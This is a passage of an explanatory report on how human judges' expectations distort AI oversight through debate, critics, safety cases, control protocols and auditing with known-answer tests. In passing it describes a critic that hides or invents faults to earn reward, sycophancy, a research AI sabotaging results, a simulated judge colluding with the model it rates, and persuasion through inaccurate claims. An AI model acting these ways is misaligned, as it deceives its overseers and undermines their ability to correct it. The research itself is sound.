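A developer can also train a critic, a system that looks for faults in another system's work and earns a reward when the judge accepts its criticism. Suppose an accepted criticism earns one point, a rejected one loses a point, and silence earns nothing. If the manager's impressions are as informative as in the debate, pointing out a real flaw in software she expects to pass gains 0.20 points on average when her lean is 0.5. When her lean is 0.92, it loses 0.14 points, so the critic would learn not to report such flaws. This is bias by omission, caused here by the judge's own expectation. In software she expects to fail, the same critic would gain 0.14 points by inventing a fault.

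*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this use of debate as a source of rewards. It has a weaker judge assess a stronger model's answer, with or without a critic's argument, and compares the resulting rewards with those from consultancy. As its title indicates, debate helps. In the signal-detection model, a judge can become more accurate either because the arguments are clearer or because her lean suits the mix of questions, which is a reason to look beyond average accuracy.

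Unlike debate, preference training has no opponent to expose a weak response. If people's expectations differ and the request doesn't reveal them, their effects on training partly cancel out. If most people share an expectation, the reward model learns to favour responses that match it. If the user's message reveals what she expects, the system can learn to give each user the answer she expects, which is sycophancy.

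*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that mistakes people make under time pressure also end up in the trained system, which earns rewards for work that only looks good. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, describe other distortions that psychologists have documented. For example, irrelevant alternatives change which option people prefer, and people often stop searching once they find something acceptable. They point out that few researchers have applied this work to judgments of open-ended text, the kind of judgment preference training mostly collects.

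Training a system can also reduce the share of its mistakes that a reviewer catches, even if her ability stays the same. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimisation concentrates a system's remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system makes equal numbers of two kinds of mistake, and a reviewer catches 80% of the kind she expects and 40% of the other. At first she catches 60% of all mistakes. If training removes every mistake she catches, three-quarters of those left are the unexpected kind, and she catches only half of the remainder. After a second round of the same training, she catches 44% of what is left. The system now makes fewer mistakes, but a test of the reviewer from before training would overstate the share she catches.

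### Why more judges with the same lean do not help

Adding judges reduces random error. If the manager and two colleagues misread a debate independently and each has a lean of 0.5, their majority verdict is right about 65% of the time when the program is flawed, up from 60% for one judge. But if each has a lean of 0.92, the majority is right only 40% of the time, down from 43% for one judge. With 11 such judges, the majority is right 32% of the time.

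Adding judges to each debate gains little, because training already averages over many verdicts. Extra judges make the reward less noisy but don't change which answer wins more often. If that answer is true, single verdicts would probably have been enough to train toward it. Extra judges make a falsehood win even more reliably when it is the answer judges expect and it already wins more often.

The judges fail as a group because a vote counts their shared expectation once for each of them. If three ideal judges with a prior of 80% pooled their impressions of the debate before taking the prior into account, they would be right about a flawed program 78% of the time, nearly twice as often as their majority vote. This assumes their misreadings are independent. If the honest debater argued badly, all three would have seen the same bad argument, and pooling their impressions would not correct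 the error.

### How UK AISI approaches systematic human error

Alignment researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, treat systematic human error as a research problem. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists people's "idiosyncratic priors" as the first cause, followed by limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It assumes that a system's output is good or bad even if nobody can tell yet, and that the system knows more about the task than the people rating its output. The goal is to design a way of collecting and combining their ratings that still rewards good output.

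Several questions in UK AISI's agenda bear on judges' expectations. One is whether developers should give more weight to ratings that people are confident in. That would help if confidence reflected evidence, but it could amplify a lean if people were confident in wrong answers, as some of the COVID-19 judges were. Another is whether people who can question a model choose the most informative questions, which is similar to choosing a source. UK AISI also asks whether pooling ratings or discussing them first would help, and how long people should spend on each rating.

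The agenda also covers human auditors who check activity that automated filters have flagged. Nearly all the cases an auditor sees may be harmless, and UK AISI is concerned that her attention will slip. Even if she stayed attentive, her expectations would be a problem. In the signal-detection model, an ideal judge who knows that one case in 100 is harmful, and who treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, has a lean of 3.1 and catches about 1% of the harmful cases. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, she should have no lean. She then catches 77% of the harmful cases but also raises a false alarm in 23% of the harmless ones.

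In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of the expertise needed to check the work. They argue that human judgements enter at every stage of training, but that researchers have hardly examined how people make them.

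### Systematic error in the safety case for debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They consider an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. This one rests on four claims:

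1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays it well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because training continues.
4. A system that is wrong so seldom cannot do unacceptable harm in its setting.

A judge's expectations threaten the second claim. To support it, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure that would follow every possible argument and counterargument and have a human, or a simulation of one, settle each line. Running that procedure would be infeasible, so debate takes a shortcut and follows a single line, chosen by debaters who anticipate how the others would go. Even a perfect shortcut is only as good as the full procedure, which depends on the human judgments it uses.

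Random errors in those judgments should average out over training, so the safety case needs a limit only on systematic error. In the earlier signal-detection example, the ideal judge with an 80% prior is therefore much worse for training than the manager with a lean of 0.5, even though the ideal judge is wrong in 15% of debates and the manager in 18%. With the manager, the truth usually wins whether the program is sound or flawed, but with the ideal judge it usually loses on one program in five.

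Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring systematic error in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare verdicts with known answers, though people may judge other subjects differently. Where nobody knows the answer, researchers could look for known biases, but they might miss others. It is unclear how low the error would have to be.

The scenario excludes questions that involve value judgments, partly because Buhl and colleagues expect less systematic bias on technical ones. They acknowledge that cognitive biases would remain, and the urn experiment supports this. Bowkis and colleagues add that breaking a research question into smaller ones doesn't remove the need for judgment. Someone still has to decide, for example, how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to the next.

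Developers would probably use an AI system to simulate the human judge, so the safety case also needs a limit on the simulation's errors. The choice of model could matter a lot. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% when it had no assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. A simulation could also misrepresent human judgment on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

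For finished research papers, the plan adds a stricter check. A version of the system trained to assess the paper debates it several times, and developers use the paper only if it comes out true every time, not just in a majority of debates. Suppose a judge with a lean of 0.92 forms an independent impression from each of five debates on a paper. A false paper would pass all five only 6% of the time, and a true one 79%. But if the paper contains a mistake that the judge reliably misses, repeating the debate won't reveal it.

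Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to secure. They are tentatively optimistic that better procedures could improve that input, but conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### Protocols that allow for mistaken judges

One response to these worries is to let a debate end without a verdict when the outcome depends on judgments that people often get wrong. This would require rules that could detect such cases. The overseer would lose some useful answers, but she would know which questions remained open.

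The UK AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way to do this. It assumes that people give wrong answers to at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution, without assuming that anyone knows which. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may replace the human's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the distribution. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive that many mistakes.

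Suppose the manager misjudges questions about how programs handle errors, these make up 2% of the questions she gets, and ε is 5%. Bob can overrule everything she says about error handling. Alice must then show that the program is sound without relying on those answers, perhaps by pointing to test results. If she can't, the claim that the program is sound fails. If the opposite claim also fails when debated, it makes sense to report that the question is undecided.

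A commenter on the post objected that any particular argument may rely on only a few questions, which could be a tiny share of all the questions people might face. Bob could then overrule every answer that matters, even if the human got them all right. Alice would need several separate arguments, too varied for Bob to overturn within his allowance. Many true statements may have only one good argument for them, and the protocol would leave those undecided.

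Even if people are wrong about few of the questions they ordinarily meet, they may be wrong about many of the questions in a debate, because trained debaters decide which questions reach the judge. If 1% of ordinary questions mislead people, and debaters steer half of their disputes to that 1%, the judge could be wrong about half of what she decides. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

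The same commenter asked how anyone could check ε when the right answers are unknown. One reply was to have a team of experts spend far more time on a sample of questions and compare the results. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it slightly. The second method shows how much human error the system can tolerate, but not how much there is. The post also leaves open how well the protocol would work with debaters of limited computing power. Bob's choice of questions is too large to write down, so he would have to commit to a saved copy of himself that can answer whether he would overrule any question.

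Strong expectations could easily exceed the allowance. If the manager made her final decision as an ideal judge with an 80% prior, she would be systematically wrong about one program in five. The method is more likely to work if debaters break the decision into small questions on which she has no particular expectation, such as whether a given line can divide by zero.

Another protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, deals with human error at a different point. One system breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. The method works only for *stable* questions, whose answer doesn't change when those probabilities shift slightly. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true, its probability is 35% when each claim has a probability of 90%, but 60% when each has a probability of 95%. A small tilt towards the expected answer on every claim therefore reverses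 the verdict. Buhl and colleagues explain that the protocol returns no answer on unstable questions like this one. But it doesn't protect against a tilt large enough to change the answer to a stable question.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same stable questions. It also proves that, without further assumptions about the structure of human judgments, no protocol can do better in a specific mathematical sense. Better rules alone therefore cannot improve debate past that limit, and further progress would need evidence about how people judge.

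### Does the truth keep its advantage?

The signal-detection model assumes that true answers make a better impression than false ones. If the gap between their averages shrank from 1.5 standard deviations to 1, a lean of just over 0.5 would let the false but expected side win most debates. An ideal judge would also lean more, because weaker evidence deserves less weight against her prior. With a prior of 80%, her lean would rise from 0.92 to 1.39, and she would catch only 19% of flawed programs.

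Stronger AI systems could narrow the gap by making false answers more convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current systems are in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants held text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for a position on UK policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

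The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had prepared for an average of eight hours and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after coaching that included practice against the AI, they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. With them, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated strongly with how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims correlated less strongly, and accurate and inaccurate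 claims had about the same association with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

A dishonest debater can add as many false claims as it likes, while an honest one is limited to true claims. If judges respond to the number of claims and can't check which are false, the dishonest debater could have the advantage. Equal word limits would remove much of that advantage, and the honest debater could point out the false claims.

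The experiments did not test that defence, because each persuader spoke without an opponent. The policy questions also had no agreed right answer, so the results cannot show how much true and false answers would differ in persuasiveness in a debate. The link between the number of claims and persuasion is partly a correlation, because the limits also changed the speed and length of messages.

The results also show that a judge's expectations give little protection from a persuasive system. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who had disagreed with its position than among those who already leaned towards it, though the first group had more room to move. Of the people who began opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen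 from 12.9 points to 1.9. An overseer who later changed her mind back could not undo a reward that a system had already received for persuading her.

In 2025, Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger, using four games that included debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but success fell in every game as the system grew stronger.

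## Procedures that limit the effect of expectations

Besides warning managers about their expectations, a department can change when a manager sees the AI reviewer's verdict, who picks the reviewer, who judges alongside her and how her accuracy is measured. Researchers have tested two of these changes on people working with AI. Several experiments, many of them in medicine, delayed an AI system's answer until people had given their own, and in every debate experiment the judge hears both sides. The evidence for mixed panels and planted test questions comes mostly from medical screening, forensic science and simple arithmetic.

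### Recording a judgement before seeing the model's answer

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first examiner had marked seven points on the print but reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a fixed order of work partly because of this error. Examiners who follow this order mark up the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, and record any later changes.

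In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) propose a stricter version called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners also state how confident they are in their first analysis, and the laboratory limits later changes, for example by capping their number or requiring a colleague's blind review before an examiner revises a judgement she had called certain. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extend the method to expert decisions in general. Experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. With this method, the manager would run the program's tests, read the code, and write down her verdict and confidence before opening the reviewer's report.

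Strong evidence shows that context sways forensic examiners. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 disciplines. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

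The evidence that a fixed order protects examiners is weaker. Ulery and colleagues gave 170 examiners pairs of prints in software that enforced the order. In 90.3% of the matches they declared, examiners had added or deleted features on the crime-scene print after seeing the other one. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since comparing two prints makes people look longer. But in the study's only false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print. The fixed order did not prevent the error, though it left a record that could have alerted a supervisor. Because everyone worked in the same order, we can't tell from this study whether the order reduces errors.

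*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) varied whether 252 people involved in death investigation saw autopsy photographs from four fatal shootings before or after a background story that suggested either suicide or homicide. Participants gave one verdict after the photographs and one after the story. About 45% of verdicts changed when the story came second, compared with 16% when the photographs came second. These figures compare group totals, so changes in opposite directions cancel out and the true rates may be higher.

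Judging the photographs first did not make people's final verdicts more independent of the story. Among people given the suicide story, those who saw the photographs first gave 94 final verdicts of suicide and 5 of homicide, while those who read the story first gave 59 and 20. Following the story was not necessarily a mistake, because photographs of a single gunshot wound may not show who fired. Many participants also skipped cases. But a manager who can learn little from the code herself might abandon her first verdict just as easily after reading a persuasive report.

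People who see AI advice only after giving an answer may stick with that answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI system's conclusions from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, although they had disagreed with the system about 1,300 times.

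On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, when the system was wrong, accuracy was 66% with the delay and 62% without it. When the system was right, accuracy was 94% with the delay and 96% without it. These differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, the delay improves overall accuracy only when the system is wrong more than a third of the time, and this system was wrong about 6% of the time across all findings. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image, but the radiologists who received the advice late found it less useful.

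Other experiments with such measures have had mixed results. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept an AI system's answer, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

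In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 85% when an AI system gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.22). *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* compares these scores with 75% for clinicians without AI and 90% for the AI system alone. Both groups would have done better by accepting the AI system's answers, so a procedure that encourages people to trust their own judgement can lower accuracy when the system is more accurate than they are.

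Some forensic scientists object to withholding context because context can make decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* counters this objection with a model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information lowers the examiner's threshold for declaring a match, which raises the risk of convicting an innocent person. An overseer loses less if the reviewer's verdict is delayed than if it is withheld entirely, because she can still use it after recording her own.

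Delaying the reviewer's verdict removes only the expectation that the verdict would have created. The manager is already 75% sure that the software is sound, and writing this down may make her more attached to it. She may also guess the verdict before she sees it. The verdict must stay hidden until she has finished investigating, not just until she has formed a first impression. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers gave a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, but they did their research after seeing it and became more confident in its wrong answers.

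A score can reveal which answer is expected. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint service that hides the database's candidate prints until the examiner has analysed the crime-scene print. The service is also considering hiding the computer's score for each candidate and shuffling the list, but this needs further research. A manager comparing several AI-written programs could receive them in random order, without the reviewer's scores.

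### Assigning the evaluator

In the urn experiment, people who chose their advisers badly did much better when somebody else assigned them the better one. Online search provides further evidence, because choosing a search term is similar to choosing a source. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of, and wrote a search term to learn about them. The healthier they believed it to be, the more their search terms leaned towards its benefits (r = 0.34). Only 8% said they wanted to confirm what they already believed.

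Leung and Urminsky then tried changing both what users did and the search tool. The topic was either caffeine's effect on health or how age affects thinking.

| Change | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users made a second search | 130 | Final beliefs still followed initial ones (r = 0.73, against 0.58 after one search) |
| Users first considered how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs | 431 | The gap in belief between people assigned opposite terms fell from 1.67 to 0.87 points |
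| The search engine showed both sides | 770 | Average belief differed by 0.60 points from that of people who saw results for their own terms |
| The search engine mixed broader results with those for the user's term | 193 | Average belief differed by 0.50 points |
| A chatbot gave a balanced answer instead of a narrow one | 793 | Average belief differed by 0.58 points |

Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the tool works better than prompting users, but they did not compare the two in a single experiment. The prompt in the second row roughly halved the effect of a narrow search. The studies that changed the tool measured how far average beliefs moved, so their results can't be compared directly with that reduction. None of the studies measured whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

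Another of their experiments better shows how much a broad search weakens an expectation. Among 751 people, each additional point of initial belief predicted a final belief 0.64 points higher for those who searched Google with their own terms, and 0.55 points higher for those who had to search for both the benefits and the risks of caffeine. The difference was statistically significant, but most of the influence of people's initial beliefs remained. Leung and Urminsky expect broad searches to help less on subjects where people resist changing their minds.

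Changing the tool has the practical advantage that users do not have to remember to do anything. They also rated the broader results as no less useful or relevant than the narrow ones. Instructions may achieve little even when the stakes are high. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, gave 293 current and future German police officers a real case of wrongful conviction. Telling officers to look for evidence against their theory, or to focus on the evidence instead of the suspect, appears to have made no difference.

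Whoever assigns the evaluator must know which one suits the question. Suppose a manager with a 75% prior faces equal numbers of commission and omission problems, with the error rates from the urn experiment. If she always sought confirmation, she would be right 87.5% of the time. If the department assigned her reviewers by tossing a coin, she would be right 86.25% of the time. If it chose the best reviewer for each problem, she would be right 92.5% of the time, but it would need to know how each reviewer tends to fail.

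Debate avoids this problem by assigning both sides, but it takes more of the judge's time. It also has the most direct evidence from AI oversight of any form of assignment. In the COVID-19 study, judges gave up fewer right answers after debate than after consultancy, but they did not correct wrong answers more often.

### Pairing judges who expect different answers

Hearing two evaluators may not improve the manager's accuracy unless she investigates their disagreements. Suppose her lenient and strict reviewers, with the error rates from the urn experiment, both assess 200 pieces of software, of which 150 are sound. They agree on 140 and are right about all of them, because neither makes the other's kind of mistake. They disagree on the other 60, of which 45 are sound. If she passes all 60, she makes 15 mistakes, the same number as with the lenient reviewer alone. But she knows that all her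 mistakes are among those 60 pieces, which she can send for closer inspection.

Human judges make mistakes in both directions, but pairing judges with opposite expectations can still help. The table uses the signal-detection model from the previous section and assumes that two judges misread debates independently. In one pair, both judges lean towards passing software by 0.5. In the other, one judge leans towards passing it by 0.5 and the other leans towards rejecting it by 0.5.

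| Out of 200 programs, 50 of them flawed | Both lean towards a pass | Opposite leans |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs that both judges pass | 8 | 2 |
| Sound programs that both judges reject | 2 | 6 |
| Disagreements | 52 | 84 |

The opposed pair lets through a quarter as many flawed programs, but leaves 84 disagreements to resolve instead of 52. Averaging the opposed judges' scores would cancel their biases and give the right verdict 86% of the time. That might be enough for a training reward, but it would discard the record of which programs need another look.

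Some professions already have procedures for disagreement. Fingerprint laboratories have a second examiner repeat the first one's work, and *Resolving latent conflict* (Rairden, Garrett and colleagues, 2018) describes consultation and conflict resolution as further safeguards. In breast screening, two readers often check the same images. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares human and AI first readers for 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. A second radiologist's odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI system. But the AI system was less accurate than the human first readers (81% against 85%), and final decisions were also less accurate when it read first.

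These second readers were not chosen for their expectations, so the study shows how people correct a machine, not how a mixed panel would perform. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, comes closer to recommending a mixed panel by suggesting that an AI system that readily reports disease might complement readers who seldom do. It also notes that arbitration can correct an AI system's errors only when the human readers don't share them.

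A panel can look diverse without disagreeing on the question at hand. The sceptics and mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study held opposing views about vaccines and masks, but their first answers to the claims were almost equally accurate. A department would do better to choose judges by the expectations they record about the software itself, and it should collect their verdicts before they confer. The person who settles disagreements also needs new evidence. Three-quarters of the 60 disputed pieces in the first example are sound, so an arbiter who relied on the manager's expectation would pass them all, including the 15 that are unsound.

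### Testing overseers on questions with known answers

A department can find out how far an overseer's expectations mislead her by slipping cases with known answers into her work. Suppose it gives the manager 200 test programs, 150 sound and 50 flawed, and she expects each one to pass. With the lean of 0.5 from the earlier model, her results would be close to these:

| Test programs | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
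|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer true (sound) | 134 of 150 | 89% | 83% to 93% |
| Expected answer false (flawed) | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| All | 164 of 200 | 82% | 76% to 87% |

Her overall accuracy is 82% despite her weakness on flawed programs, because sound programs count three times as much as flawed ones (0.75 × 89% + 0.25 × 60%). The Wilson interval for flawed programs is wide because the test had only 50 of them. It includes values below 50%, so the department could not rule out that she passes most flawed software. If she caught 60 out of 100, the interval would narrow to a range of 50.2% to 69.1%. The department should therefore use equal numbers of sound and flawed programs if it can test her on only 200. It could still estimate her overall accuracy on ordinary work by weighting her result on sound programs at 75% and her result on flawed programs at 25%.

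If the manager notices that half the test programs are flawed, the test may change the expectation it is meant to measure. In the signal-detection model, an ideal judge who expects 75% of programs to be sound catches 51% of flaws in ordinary work. If she knows that half the programs in a test are flawed, she no longer leans toward judging them sound and catches 77%, so the test greatly overstates how well she does in ordinary work. Mixing the test programs into her ordinary work reduces this problem. If one program in 20 is a test and half the tests are flawed, the share of flawed programs she sees rises only from 25% to about 26%.

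Forensic science offers a reason for such tests and another way to run them. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* discusses how examiners may make more mistakes when either matching or non-matching prints are rare, which is a reason to score the rare answer separately. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes giving an examiner the suspect's print alongside at least one "filler" from somebody else. If she matches the crime-scene print to the filler, her supervisors know at once she has made a mistake. The department could similarly give an overseer a model's answer alongside one the department knows is wrong.

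Researchers in AI oversight already divide their results in related ways. Carro and colleagues separated judges by whether their general belief was right, and Kenton and colleagues separated questions by whether the model had chosen the right answer. A routine audit would do the same for working overseers, but finding suitable cases would take a long time. If a quarter of ordinary software is flawed, experts would have to check about 400 pieces to find 100 flawed ones. Planting flaws would be quicker, but planted flaws might be easier to spot than those an AI system produces. Either way, the audit can include only flaws that somebody can confirm, so it may overstate how well the manager judges work that no expert can check.
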